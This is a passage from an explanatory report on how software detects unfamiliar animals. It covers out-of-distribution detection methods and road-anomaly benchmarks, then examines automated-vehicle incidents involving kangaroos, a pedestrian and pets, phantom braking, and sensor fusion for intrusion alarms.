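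Each of these causes needs a different remedy. Labelled pictures of kangaroos help if that species was missing from the training data, pictures from more sites help with unfamiliar backgrounds, and better lighting or classifying the animal again as it comes closer helps with bad pictures. The causes often combine. If the software misses a kangaroo on a dark road in a country where it has never been tested, it will be hard to tell which one caused the error.

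### How can software notice the unfamiliar?

Nobody can collect pictures of everything that might wander onto a road, so researchers have also tried to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The aim is for the software to flag something as unfamiliar, even if it can't identify it.

The simplest method is a confidence threshold, which rejects the top label if its softmax share is too low. A threshold of 80% would accept the kangaroo as a deer and the bobcat as a raccoon. Raising it to 90% would reject both, along with many correct labels. The method only works when an unfamiliar object produces several similar scores, with no label far ahead of the rest.

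A variant called an energy score keeps information about the overall level of the raw scores, which softmax discards. It uses the logarithm of the total in the third column of the kangaroo table. That is 4.2 in the original example, but −5.8 if every raw score is 10 points lower. The software can therefore separate a picture that fits "deer" well from one that fits everything badly. The method still fails if the unfamiliar animal produces a high raw score, as a kangaroo might if the network recognises deer by their brown fur and long ears.

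Another option is to train the network on examples of strange objects, so that it learns to give them low confidence. How well this works depends on how well the examples cover the objects that appear later. *SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on such examples by measuring how far each part of a picture is from ordinary training data.

Their system first passes the picture through two large vision networks, which other researchers had already trained on general images. This gives a set of features, z, for each small patch. For each known category y, the system then estimates p(z | y), the density of the training patches of that category around z. It does this with a normalizing flow, a reversible function that reshapes a complicated cloud of points into a bell curve, where density is easy to calculate. Finally, it adds up the densities, weighted by how common each category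 is:

p(z) = the sum of p(z | y) × P(y) over all known categories

A low p(z) means the patch is unlike anything in the training data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the only two categories are road, with a weight of 0.7, and vegetation, with a weight of 0.3. A patch of asphalt has a density of 0.5 among road patches and 0.01 among vegetation patches, so p(z) is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.353. A patch of cow has densities of 0.001 and 0.004 among road and vegetation patches, so p(z) is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.004 = 0.0019.

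A classifier using the same numbers would label the cow as vegetation with 63% confidence, because vegetation contributes 0.0012 of the 0.0019 total. But that total is about 186 times lower than for asphalt, which shows that neither label fits.

This method fails when the features of an unfamiliar animal are close to those of something ordinary. It can also flag harmless but unusual things. In one picture from Delić and colleagues, a drawing on the road surface gets a high anomaly score.

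To remove such mistakes, the system uses a separate program, SAM3, to divide the picture into objects and average the scores within each one. It then uses SAM3 to find all the road, sidewalk, terrain, vegetation and sky, and gives those areas the lowest anomaly score in the picture. This keeps the system from flagging the drawing, but the system would also miss a brown deer on a brown bank if SAM3 labeled the deer as terrain.

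There is some evidence that this last step can hide real objects. On one set of small road obstacles, when the system's threshold was set to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels, it wrongly flagged 11.0% of ordinary pixels with the step and 6.7% without it. The step probably suppressed some of the obstacles, so the threshold had to be lowered to catch them. On the same pictures, though, the step raised average precision from 77% to 81%, so it helped at most thresholds.

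Another approach is reconstruction. As Chan and colleagues explain, a generative model redraws the picture, and the software compares the result with the original pixel by pixel. A model trained on streets without animals should redraw the asphalt well and a cow badly, so the cow shows up as a large difference. But a very good model may copy the cow so accurately that the software misses it. A poor model will also get shadows and road signs wrong, and each mistake will look like an obstacle.

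The newest approach replaces the fixed list of categories with phrases that the user supplies. An open-vocabulary vision-language model learns from captioned pictures to turn both images and text into lists of numbers, so that the numbers for a picture of a kangaroo are close to those for the word "kangaroo". To classify an object, the software measures how similar its numbers are to those of each phrase, so adding a new animal only requires typing its name.

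These models are useful because "animal" can cover species that nobody thought to list. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) uses one, CLIP, to label every pixel without an anomaly threshold. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), a system that uses language improves average precision by 6.4 points over an earlier system on images of unusual objects in road scenes.

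But the software still compares a picture with phrases someone supplied. If those phrases are "road", "car" and "person", none of them fits a kangaroo. Very general phrases like "unknown object" may not help much, since few captions describe anything that way. Delić and colleagues make a similar criticism of VL4AD, an earlier language-based method that relies on a hand-made list of concepts. A larger vocabulary also doesn't add detail to a dark or blurred picture.

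### How well do these methods find animals on roads?

Chan and colleagues' SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark is one of the main tests for these methods. Its first part has 100 pictures from the web, each with at least one object outside the Cityscapes categories, such as an animal or a strange vehicle. The second part has 327 pictures of obstacles on roads in Switzerland and Germany, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The correct answers are secret, so researchers have to submit their results to a server for scoring, which makes it harder to tune a system to the test.

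Animals make up a large part of this field's test material. *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* reports that animals appear in 30 of the 60 pictures in RoadAnomaly, an older set from which the first part of the benchmark was developed.

By 2026, scores on the benchmark were close to the maximum. The best average precision Delić and colleagues list for unusual objects is 96.3%, from a 2024 method called UNO. Their own system scores 95.9% on unusual objects and 95.5% on obstacles, the highest obstacle score they list. When it detects 95% of the obstacle pixels, it wrongly flags only 0.04% of the ordinary road, or about 300 pixels in a two-megapixel picture. VL4AD did much worse on obstacles, at 78.7%, perhaps because many of them are small.

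Results on a newer and larger benchmark, ISSU, are less impressive. ISSU has its own training pictures, so researchers can compare systems trained on its roads with systems trained on Cityscapes. The table gives the share of ordinary pixels that each system wrongly flags when it detects 95% of the pixels of unusual objects. EAM is an older method from 2023.

| Test | EAM | SAFe |
|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, unusual objects | 4.1% | 4.1% |
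| ISSU still pictures, trained on Cityscapes | 95.4% | 16.9% |
| ISSU still pictures, trained on ISSU | 4.2% | 17.7% |
| ISSU video, trained on Cityscapes | 96.4% | 20.4% |
| ISSU video, trained on ISSU | 91.4% | 19.0% |

The two systems are equally good on the older benchmark, but at this setting EAM is useless on ISSU's still pictures unless it has trained on pictures from the same collection. This closely resembles the camera-trap result. Even training on the same collection does not help EAM much on video. SAFe is far more consistent, probably because its features come from networks trained on a much wider range of images, but it still flags a sixth of the ordinary pixels, which would make it hard to use on a real road.

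The 95% target matters because it is demanding, and the last few pixels may be the hardest to find. On ISSU's still pictures, EAM trained on Cityscapes has a higher average precision than SAFe, 54.5% against 32.1%. EAM finds the obvious objects with fewer mistakes, but a system for avoiding collisions also needs to find the rest, and EAM has to flag almost everything to do that.

Counting pixels also gives large animals too much influence. In the first part of SegmentMeIfYouCan, the unusual objects take up from 0.5% to 40% of an image. One cow that fills 40% of an image therefore counts as much as 80 distant animals that fill 0.5% each, even though the distant animals are the ones a vehicle still has time to avoid.

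Scores are much lower when researchers count whole objects. OoDIS, a benchmark that adds labels for individual objects to the same pictures, counts an object as found only if the predicted area overlaps the real one enough. With a required overlap of 50%, SAFe has an average precision of 26.3% on the unusual objects and 66.7% on the obstacles. These figures are low partly because software loses points for merging two cows into one blob, which hardly matters for safety because the car would still stop. Even so, a score of 96% for pixels doesn't mean that the system finds 96% of animals.

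CODA, which Li, Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests object detectors on 1,500 difficult driving scenes with more than 30 categories of object. Detectors trained on large driving datasets found no more than 12.8% of its unusual objects, averaged over several levels of required overlap between the detection and the object. The result is evidence that ordinary training leaves gaps, but it is four years old and may not reflect how large those gaps are today.

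*COOOL* (AlShami, Kalita and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 dashcam videos of hazards that include kangaroos and wild boars. The videos have about 40,000 labelled boxes around animals, but each animal gets a new box in every frame. An animal that stays in view for 10 seconds at 30 frames a second gets 300 boxes, so if that were typical, the 40,000 boxes would represent only about 130 animals. Across the whole dataset, more than 10,000 boxes are smaller than 50 by 50 pixels.

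COOOL gives entrants video with boxes already drawn around the objects, so a high score would not show that a system can find animals. Entrants have to determine when the driver starts to react, which boxed object is the hazard, and what that object is called. The final score is the average accuracy across these three tasks. A system with 90% accuracy on the driver's reaction and 30% on each of the other two tasks would score 50%.

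*Zero-shot Hazard Identification in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which describes a COOOL entry, notes that the dataset's videos come from different parts of the world and vary in quality. This makes COOOL more realistic than a set of clear pictures from one country, but every video was chosen because something unusual happens in it.

Railways have fewer public tests of this kind. RailSem19, a widely used set from 2019, has 8,500 pictures taken from the front of trains and trams. Its 19 categories include people, cars and several types of track, but no animals. A model trained only on RailSem19 therefore has the same problem with a deer as one trained only on Cityscapes. A good score on the 19 categories would not reveal this problem.

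### What would happen on a real road?

Every picture in the first part of SegmentMeIfYouCan contains something unusual, but most road pictures contain no strange animals, so the benchmark can't show how often a system would raise an alarm on an empty road. If a car's software checks 10 pictures a second, it checks 36,000 an hour. If one in every 1,000 pictures produced a false detection large enough to cause braking, there would be 36 false detections an hour. The car would brake less often than that if the false detections came in clusters or the software waited for several in a row, but waiting would also delay its response to a real deer.

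*2COOOL* (AlShami, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2025), the follow-up to COOOL, comes closer to this situation. It describes a challenge in which entrants have to search normal driving data for hazards and write a report on each incident. This tests whether software can pick out rare events, although a system that writes reports can take longer than one that has to brake.

Slow processing is a serious problem for the best methods. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process one picture on a powerful graphics card. In that time, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 107 metres, and a train at 200 kilometres an hour travels about 430 metres. Dividing the picture into objects and refining the scores takes three-quarters of the processing time. Without that step, the car would still travel about 27 metres, and average precision on the set of small obstacles would drop from 81% to 60%. Faster hardware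 would help, but a system that needs several seconds of processing to reach its test score can't yet match that score on the road.

Bad weather and darkness are also poorly covered. SegmentMeIfYouCan has another 85 obstacle pictures taken at night or in extreme weather such as snowstorms, but Chan and colleagues left these out of the main experiments because they differed so much from the other pictures. Many animals are most active around dusk and at night, when cameras work worst.

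These benchmarks test camera software on its own. A vehicle may also have radar or laser sensors that detect a solid object without identifying it, so the car could still brake for a kangaroo that the camera software misses. Even perfect recognition would not help if the car's planning software ignored the result. AlShami and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most automated vehicles still operate on the assumption that what they encounter will resemble their training data, though they gave no figures from manufacturers to support this.

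## What do automated road vehicles do about animals?

An automated car has to determine whether something is on the road, then decide whether to brake or steer around it. That decision depends on where the object will be in a second or two, so the software measures the object's distance, tracks it and predicts its path.

The software predicts how an object will move partly from the category it has assigned to that object. It predicts that a parked car will stay where it is and a cyclist will continue along the lane, but a deer on the verge is much harder to predict. Scott Moura, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, told Mission Local (2025) that cars have to detect an animal and also predict how it will behave, including how it will react to the car.

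A car that mistakes a kangaroo for a deer can still brake for it, but a correct label won't help much if the car misjudges the animal's position.

### Volvo's kangaroos

Volvo's 2017 S90 and XC90 models had a system called Large Animal Detection, designed to detect deer, elk and caribou, according to the BBC's *Volvo's driverless cars 'confused' by kangaroos*. Volvo had developed the technology in Sweden with animals such as moose, reindeer and cows, which it described as larger and slower than kangaroos. When Volvo studied kangaroos in Australia, their hopping caused errors in the system's distance estimates.

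David Pickett, Volvo Australia's technical manager, said that a kangaroo in the air "looks like it's further away, then it lands and it looks closer". The Truth About Cars' *Defiant Kangaroos Stand Firmly in Path of Soulless, Self-Driving Future* (2017) explains that Volvo's system used the ground as its reference point.

The geometry is simple. A single camera can't measure distance directly, but it can measure how far below the horizon an animal's feet appear. If the feet are on flat ground, the distance is the camera's height divided by the tangent of that angle. If the feet are in the air, they appear closer to the horizon, and the formula gives too large a distance:

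estimated distance = true distance × camera height ÷ (camera height − height of the feet)

Suppose the camera is 1.3 metres above the road and a kangaroo 40 metres away has its feet half a metre off the ground. The estimated distance is 40 × 1.3 ÷ 0.8 = 65 metres. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 55 metres to stop. It should therefore brake immediately, but the estimate places the kangaroo 10 metres beyond the car's stopping distance.

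Radar doesn't use the ground as a reference, so it shouldn't make this mistake. The World Economic Forum's *Kangaroos are confusing self-driving cars* (2017) says Volvo's kangaroo system used both radar and a camera. Pickett's explanation doesn't make clear why the radar failed to correct the error. Perhaps the software relied on the camera to decide which radar echoes came from an animal.

A car can also judge the danger by measuring how fast an object grows in the picture. If an animal's image is 20 pixels wide and grows by 10 pixels a second, the car will reach the animal in about two seconds, whatever its distance or species. But this works badly if the animal keeps changing shape, and Pickett said that a kangaroo looks different when it is sitting, standing and moving.

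Carmakers can't ignore kangaroos in Australia, where they account for 80% of animal collisions, according to a motorists' association cited by ITS International. But Volvo's problem came up during development, in cars with human drivers, and Pickett said it would not delay driverless cars in Australia.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The fault it found could also affect any animal that is hard to label.

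The car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, so she was roughly 110 metres away, and it needed only about 28 metres to stop. But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement. It also treated any object labelled "other" as stationary. Smart Cities Dive reported that the software didn't account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

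Losing the record was so damaging because measuring speed takes time. Suppose each reading of a person's position is typically off by 10 centimetres. With two readings a tenth of a second apart, the error in speed is about √2 × 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1.4 metres a second. That is a normal walking speed, so the software can't tell whether the person is moving. If the readings are a full second apart, the error falls to 0.14 metres a second. A system that starts again with every new label keeps going back to the larger error.

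With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the car planned to steer around an object it had classified as stationary. At 1.2 seconds, it classified Herzberg as a bicycle moving into its path and detected an emergency, but it still didn't brake hard. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried that false alarms would make the test car brake or swerve violently. The safety driver was supposed to take over in such emergencies, but Fortune (2019) reports that she was watching a video.

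Braking even that late would have slowed the car considerably. *Blind Spot*, an account of the crash from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts the car's speed at 40 miles an hour 1.2 seconds before impact. If the car had started full braking 0.3 seconds later, it would have hit her at about 22 miles an hour.

Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact. That is the company's own claim, but it is plausible given how early the car detected her.

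Engineers have a reason to connect movement with labels, because bicycles and trucks move differently. When the software relabels an object, for example from a deer to a dog or a bush, it should change only its prediction of what the object will do next, because the record of where the object has been is still correct.

### The cat under the car

Late on 27 October 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi ran over a cat called KitKat outside the San Francisco shop where he lived. Three days later, Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, said the cat had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

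Two witnesses told Mission Local that KitKat first sat in front of the car for five to eight seconds. Security footage released by the shop's owner in December shows that the cat was then under the car for about 25 seconds. A woman crouched by the front right tyre to coax him out. She stepped back, and the car drove off within seconds.

By then, Waymo had given a fuller account to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. According to the report Waymo filed in November, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), the cat sat partly under the car's front right corner and moved further under as a pedestrian reached for him. The car then pulled away, and its rear right tyre hit him at 5 miles an hour. This account matches the footage much better than "darted" does. Waymo later said it had left the woman out of its public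 statement because it didn't want her to feel blamed.

Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, said the car had almost certainly detected KitKat while he was in front of it, but had no way to detect him underneath. Automated cars don't have sensors there because the sensors would quickly get dirty. She also said the cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight, because they "don't have a memory".

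This is probably too sweeping. Even Uber's software in 2018 recorded movement, although it repeatedly discarded the record, and tracking software commonly predicts a hidden object's position for a short time. But if a car keeps track of a hidden cat for only two seconds, it will still run the cat over after 25 seconds.

KitKat might have survived if the car had followed a simple rule to stay stopped until anything that went under it had come out. But a cat might leave by a route the sensors can't see, so the car would need a way to confirm that the cat had gone.

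In 2023, a car from another company, Cruise, failed to detect a woman pinned beneath it and dragged her 20 feet. Improving the software's ability to recognize cats would not have helped in either case.

Cummings thought a human driver could have seen the cat go under the car and checked. Some drivers would have missed the cat, though, because it's hard to see the road beside the front right tyre from the driver's seat. A stronger argument that a human would have done better is that most drivers would have noticed a woman crouching by the wheel and wondered what she was doing, and she could have spoken to them.

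About five weeks after KitKat died, another Waymo car hit a small, unleashed dog in San Francisco, as Mission Local reported. A passenger thought the dog weighed 20 to 30 pounds and wasn't sure a human driver would have avoided it. According to Waymo's federal report on what appears to be the same collision, the car was going 20 miles an hour and hit the animal with its front right side. The dog was so badly injured that it had to be put down, according to KTVU's *Waymo hits a dog in San Francisco*.

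In other reports, the car had very little time to react. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Austin hit what appeared to be a cat that came out from behind a parked vehicle on a narrow street. A cat running at 3 metres a second crosses a one-metre gap in a third of a second. A car at 20 miles an hour travels about 3 metres in that time and needs nearly 6 metres to stop, even if it brakes instantly. The only sure way to avoid such a collision is to drive more slowly past parked cars.

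In October 2026 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, explained why the company's driverless taxis in Austin stop at 11 p.m. He said the main task was to avoid pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Potter points out in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night* that Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo's newest system also has six radars and four lidars. A lidar measures distance with its own laser light, so it doesn't depend on contrast between the kitten and the road.

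Musk nevertheless called Waymo's cars "pet destroyers" a few days later (Price, 2026, *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’ as robotaxi rivals clash*). He was promoting a Tesla update for detecting animals at night, so this is a competitor's opinion. KitKat's death isn't much evidence for cameras over lidar, since neither can see under the car.

### How often do they hit animals?

American companies that operate automated cars have had to report crashes to NHTSA since 2021. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had been in at least 14 collisions with animals, five of which killed the animal, according to the No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog*. The centre is a campaign group, but Slashdot's *Waymo Hits a Dog In San Francisco, Reigniting Safety Debate* (2025) quotes a press report with the same total.

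Waymo had reported about 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, with roughly one animal collision for every 9 million miles. Mission Local estimates that human drivers in the US hit more than a million animals a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so they hit about one animal every 3.2 million miles. On these figures, Waymo's cars hit animals about a third as often as human drivers do.

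That comparison is too weak to rely on. Many collisions between human drivers and animals happen on fast country roads with a lot of deer, while Waymo has driven mostly in cities. This makes Waymo look better than it should. But few people report hitting a cat or a squirrel, so the human total is probably far too low. Some of Waymo's collisions may also have happened with a test driver on board, and the 127 million miles exclude those trips.

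To compare automated vehicles fairly with human drivers, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes in their final sample met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 35% fewer in San Francisco. These results cover all kinds of crashes that a reasonable person would report, which probably excludes most collisions with small animals.

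Some crash statistics leave out small animals because they exclude impacts that barely change the car's speed. Waymo (2025) reported in the release notes for its safety data that three crashes with small animals changed the car's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. When a 2,200-kilogram car hits a 5-kilogram cat at 20 miles an hour, it slows by about 0.05 miles an hour. An animal would need to weigh about 116 kilograms to slow the car by 1 mile an hour at that speed, so a comparison that excludes smaller changes would exclude every cat and nearly every dog.

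The reporting rules also changed in June 2025. Companies previously had to report any physical contact, but the new thresholds are closer to those for police reports. A future fall in reported animal collisions could therefore be due to the rule change alone.

In January 2026, a Waymo car in Texas hit a raccoon despite slowing down, and in May, another in Burlingame, California, hit a deer at 48 miles an hour. Collision reports like these leave out the animals that the cars avoided. Waymo could make its record much easier to judge by publishing how often its cars brake for animals and how often they still hit them.

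### Braking for nothing

A car can avoid more animals by braking at the slightest sign of one, but it will then brake more often for shadows, bags and empty road, which drivers call phantom braking.

In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 416,000 Teslas after receiving 354 complaints in nine months about unexpected braking, often at highway speeds. That month it also opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas, which it widened to about 3 million in 2024. These cars all had human drivers, and the complaints don't show how often unexpected braking went unreported.

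Sudden braking has also been a problem in driverless cars. NHTSA began investigating Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, in 2024, after two of its test vehicles braked suddenly and motorcyclists hit them from behind. Zoox recalled its software in 2025 to reduce unexpected hard braking.

If both vehicles in such a crash are travelling at the same speed and brake equally hard, the closing speed grows only until the driver behind reacts, so it equals the deceleration multiplied by the reaction time. If the first car brakes at 7 metres a second every second and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, the closing speed is 10.5 metres a second, or about 23 miles an hour. At 67 miles an hour, the second car needs a gap of about 45 metres to avoid a collision. If the first car brakes at only 3 metres a second every second, the driver behind has a good chance of braking harder and avoiding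 the crash.

In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127, as NHTSA issued it in 2024, requires new cars to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians from 2029. It also includes two modest tests for unnecessary braking. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars. In both, automatic braking must not decelerate the car at more than a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity.

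These tests cover two well-known causes of phantom braking, but neither includes a bird, a plastic bag or a dog on the pavement. They are also too short to detect a rare fault. A car that brakes for nothing once every 10,000 miles would almost certainly pass, but a million such cars, each driven 10,000 miles a year, would brake for nothing a million times a year.

### Should a car brake hard or swerve for an animal?

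Road safety organisations commonly tell drivers to brake for a deer and stay in their lane. A driver who swerves may hit a tree or an oncoming car, and the deer may run the same way. Moose are a harder case because a car can knock a moose's legs away and bring its body through the windscreen. Swedish car testers use a swerving test, the "moose test", to check whether a car stays upright when a driver suddenly steers around an obstacle.

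Braking for an animal can also be deadly. In 2010 a Canadian driver, Emma Czornobaj, stopped on a highway near Montreal to help ducklings. A motorcyclist and his teenage daughter ran into her car and died, and a jury convicted her.

Most people would put human safety first. In the Moral Machine experiment, a large online survey that Awad and colleagues described in 2018, people chose whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. Sparing people over animals was one of the strongest preferences. The German transport ministry's ethics commission had also concluded in 2017 that cars should accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.

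Others think this leaves animals with too little protection. The philosophers Peter Singer and Yip Fai Tse argue in *AI ethics: the case for including animals* that designers of AI systems, including self-driving cars, should take animals' interests into account for the animals' own sake.

The two sides disagree more in principle than they need to on the road. The survey asked about deaths that were certain to happen, while a real car usually has to weigh the likely death of an animal against a small risk to people. Always putting human safety first, however small the risk, would mean never braking for a cat, because any braking carries some risk, and hardly anyone drives that way. But if a motorcycle is close behind on a fast road, even people who care a lot about cats may accept that the car shouldn't brake hard.

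An automated car has an advantage because it can watch the animal and the traffic behind it at the same time. It can brake hard if the road behind is empty and more gently if someone is following closely. It should steer around the animal only if its sensors show that the space is clear.

The label matters for this choice because it is worth risking a rear-end collision to save a child, but perhaps not to save a squirrel. The car should still act before it is sure. If hitting a person is 1,000 times worse than the expected harm from braking, the car should brake whenever there is more than a 0.1% chance that the object is a person. The classifier in the earlier kangaroo example assigned 11% to "person", far above that threshold, even though it labelled the animal a deer.

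A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how dangerous it could be for a car to delay braking until it can better identify what is ahead. A child ran out from behind a tall SUV, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting the child, who had minor injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour.

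If the car braked at 7 metres per second squared, it slowed down over about 3.6 metres. Waiting another 0.3 seconds to tell whether the object was a child or a dog would have used up 2.3 of those metres. The car would then have hit the child at about 14 miles an hour, the same speed as Waymo's hypothetical human driver.

### What do the rules require?

The 2024 American braking standard doesn't require cars to detect or brake for animals. The federal reporting order can require a company to report a collision with an animal, but a report doesn't mean the company broke a rule. Dagens PS's *Koppla husdjuren*, a Swedish article from October 2026, says Waymo doesn't seem to have faced any legal penalty for the cat or the dog.

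After KitKat's death, Jackie Fielder, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, called on the state to let voters in each county decide whether to allow driverless cars. Even experts who criticised Waymo told Mission Local that they couldn't support her proposal. It also would not have made the cars better at avoiding animals in counties that allowed them.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a car's accident-avoidance system to give human life the highest priority when some harm is unavoidable. It doesn't specify how much risk to people is acceptable to save an animal.

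Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general standard based on careful and competent human drivers, who would presumably brake for a dog when it was safe to do so. The older Road Traffic Act 1988 requires a driver who injures certain animals to stop, and to report the accident if they don't give their details to someone with good reason to ask for them. This applies to dogs, horses, cows, donkeys, mules, sheep, pigs and goats, but not cats.

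## Which methods separate people from animals, and what do they miss?

Automated cars compare readings from several sensors and track each object over time. Security engineers use the same two methods at fences and on railways, and some also use software that classifies video. These methods can remove most of the alarms that animals cause, but the trials have counted the alarms removed much more carefully than they have counted the people missed.

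### Combining sensors

The invented fence from earlier, with one intruder and 18,250 animal passages a year, now gets a second sensor. Each sensor detects 95% of intruders and responds to 2% of animals. If their errors are independent, the chances multiply, so an alarm that requires both sensors responds to 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of intruders and 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of animals.

If either sensor can raise the alarm, the pair misses an intruder only when both sensors do, so it catches 1 − 0.05 × 0.05 = 99.75% of intruders. It also raises the alarm for 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 3.96% of animals.

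| Rule for raising an alarm | Intruders detected | Animal passages that raise an alarm | Animal alarms a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95% | 2% | 365 |
| Both of two sensors | 90.25% | 0.04% | 7 |
| Either of two sensors | 99.75% | 3.96% | 723 |
| Any two of three sensors | 99.3% | 0.12% | 22 |

Requiring both sensors to trigger before an alarm sounds removes 98% of the animal alarms, but it raises the share of intruders missed from 5% to 9.75%. Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to agree results in fewer animal alarms and fewer missed intruders than using one sensor.

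These figures are too optimistic for a site with deer, because some animals are much more likely than others to trip both sensors. Suppose one in 50 passing animals is a deer and the rest are rabbits. Each sensor responds to 80% of the deer and 0.4% of the rabbits, which still averages about 2%. But both sensors respond to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the deer, or 1.28% of all passages. The site would then have about 234 animal alarms a year instead of 7.

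A second sensor helps most if it measures something the first one doesn't. A pressure plate and a buried seismic sensor both respond to heavy animals, so a deer that trips one will probably trip the other. Pairing the plate with a camera should filter out more of the false alarms from deer, at least in good light.

Both sensors can also miss the same people. If the same 5% of intruders give weak readings on both, an alarm that either sensor can raise still catches only 95% of intruders, not the 99.75% it would catch if the misses were independent.

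Commercial software often requires more than one sensor to detect something before it raises an alarm. SecurityInformed's *Sensor fusion software combines SpotterRF radar with Sensei Mastermind*, which relays a supplier's claims, describes a system that suppresses an alarm from one device unless enough others confirm it. At many British level crossings, by contrast, a radar and a set of laser scanners check the space between the barriers, and the signals stay red unless both find it clear. The lasers scan close to the ground, where the radar could miss someone who has fallen.

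Driverless metros have been slower to combine sensors. According to a presentation from the American Public Transportation Association (APTA), none of the systems it reviewed used a combination such as radar and video analysis in place of platform doors. All of them had cameras, but only to help staff respond to an alarm.

### Judging a path instead of a moment

Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, has worked on combining sensors since at least the 1990s, when Nelson described a device whose visible-light, infrared and radar sensors rotated once a second. The laboratory's newer method, deliberate motion analytics, also uses an object's movement over time.

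*A Novel Architecture for Intrusion Detection Based On “Deliberate Motion Analytics”* (Russell, Stern and Blemel, 2022) outlines how deliberate motion analytics works. Each new radar or video reading could be a new object, the next position of an object the software is already tracking, or noise. The software considers several of these explanations at once, predicts where each tracked object should appear next, and compares the predictions with the next reading. It then assigns a higher probability to the explanations that predicted well. It can also postpone a decision if more readings are likely to settle it.

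Bayes' rule shows why waiting helps. At the invented fence, the odds that a passing body is a person start at 1 to 18,250. Suppose the movement seen each second is twice as likely if the body is a person as it is if the body is an animal. The odds then double every second, reaching about 1 to 18 after 10 seconds and nearly 2 to 1 in favour of a person after 15.

A person running at 3 metres a second covers 45 metres in those 15 seconds. The calculation also assumes that each second adds independent evidence, which is often untrue. A deer following a trail to water, for example, may move as steadily as a person for the whole 15 seconds.

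Weather is an easier problem because rain and blowing leaves cause scattered readings that rarely line up into a path. Russell (2023), in *Deliberate Motion Analytics (DMA)*, reports that radar and video at one site raised over 150,000 nuisance alarms in the second half of 2015, and the software forwarded only one of them.

The results with animals are less consistent. In early 2022, Sandia tested the system for 61 hours at the D.C. Cook nuclear plant on Lake Michigan. Weather and waves caused no alarms, but wildlife caused more than the Department of Energy's standard allows. The system also fell short in detecting people who were running, and Russell says it needed a faster sensor to do so. That August, the radar at the Waterford plant in Louisiana raised hundreds of alarms for birds in 15 days. The software cut these to fewer than one a day, which met the standard.

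A desert test looks better, with no nuisance alarms in 28 hours, but it is weak evidence about animals. Russell (2021), in *Performance of DMA Fused Radar and Video*, attributes 770 of the radar's 15,388 unfiltered alarms and 7,161 of the video system's 143,211 to wildlife. Both counts are almost exactly 5% of the total, so staff probably estimated them rather than identifying each animal.

Twenty-eight hours is also very short. If nuisance alarms occur at random, a system that averages 2.6 a day has a 5% chance of raising none in that time. Russell wrote in 2021 that it was premature to state a nuisance alarm rate. In *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, Russell (2026) still presented a 28-hour data collection, alongside a claim that the system exceeds the department's requirements.

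The desert test did measure misses. Testers walked, ran, crawled on their hands and knees, and crawled on their stomachs, 35 times each, and the system detected every attempt. This shows with 95% confidence that the system detects each type of movement at least 92% of the time under those conditions. Sandia has since run at least 576 more tests at a mock-up of a small reactor site.

### What the video trials measured

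Montreal's metro has one of the largest video systems for detecting people on the tracks. The main account, SecurityInfoWatch's *Guarding the Tracks in Montreal*, is by the chief executive of the company that supplies the software, so its figures come from the vendor. The software analyzes video from almost 300 cameras to detect people walking or running. Staff have to mark the forbidden area in each camera's view and redraw it if anyone moves the camera.

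STM, the transit authority, set a limit of 0.5 false alarms per camera a day. In two test periods, in 2009 and 2011, the system averaged 0.15 to 0.20 and detected about 95% of people. STM could measure detection well because its work crews enter the tracks about 200 times a day. At a 95% detection rate, the software misses about 10 of those entries daily, and a week of entries is enough to estimate the rate to within about one percentage point.

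The supplier also says there were at least five correct detections for every false alarm, which is hard to reproduce from the other figures. Almost 300 cameras at 0.15 to 0.20 false alarms each would raise roughly 45 to 60 a day, and 95% of 200 entries is 190, so the ratio would be between three and four to one. It could reach five to one if a crew often set off several cameras.

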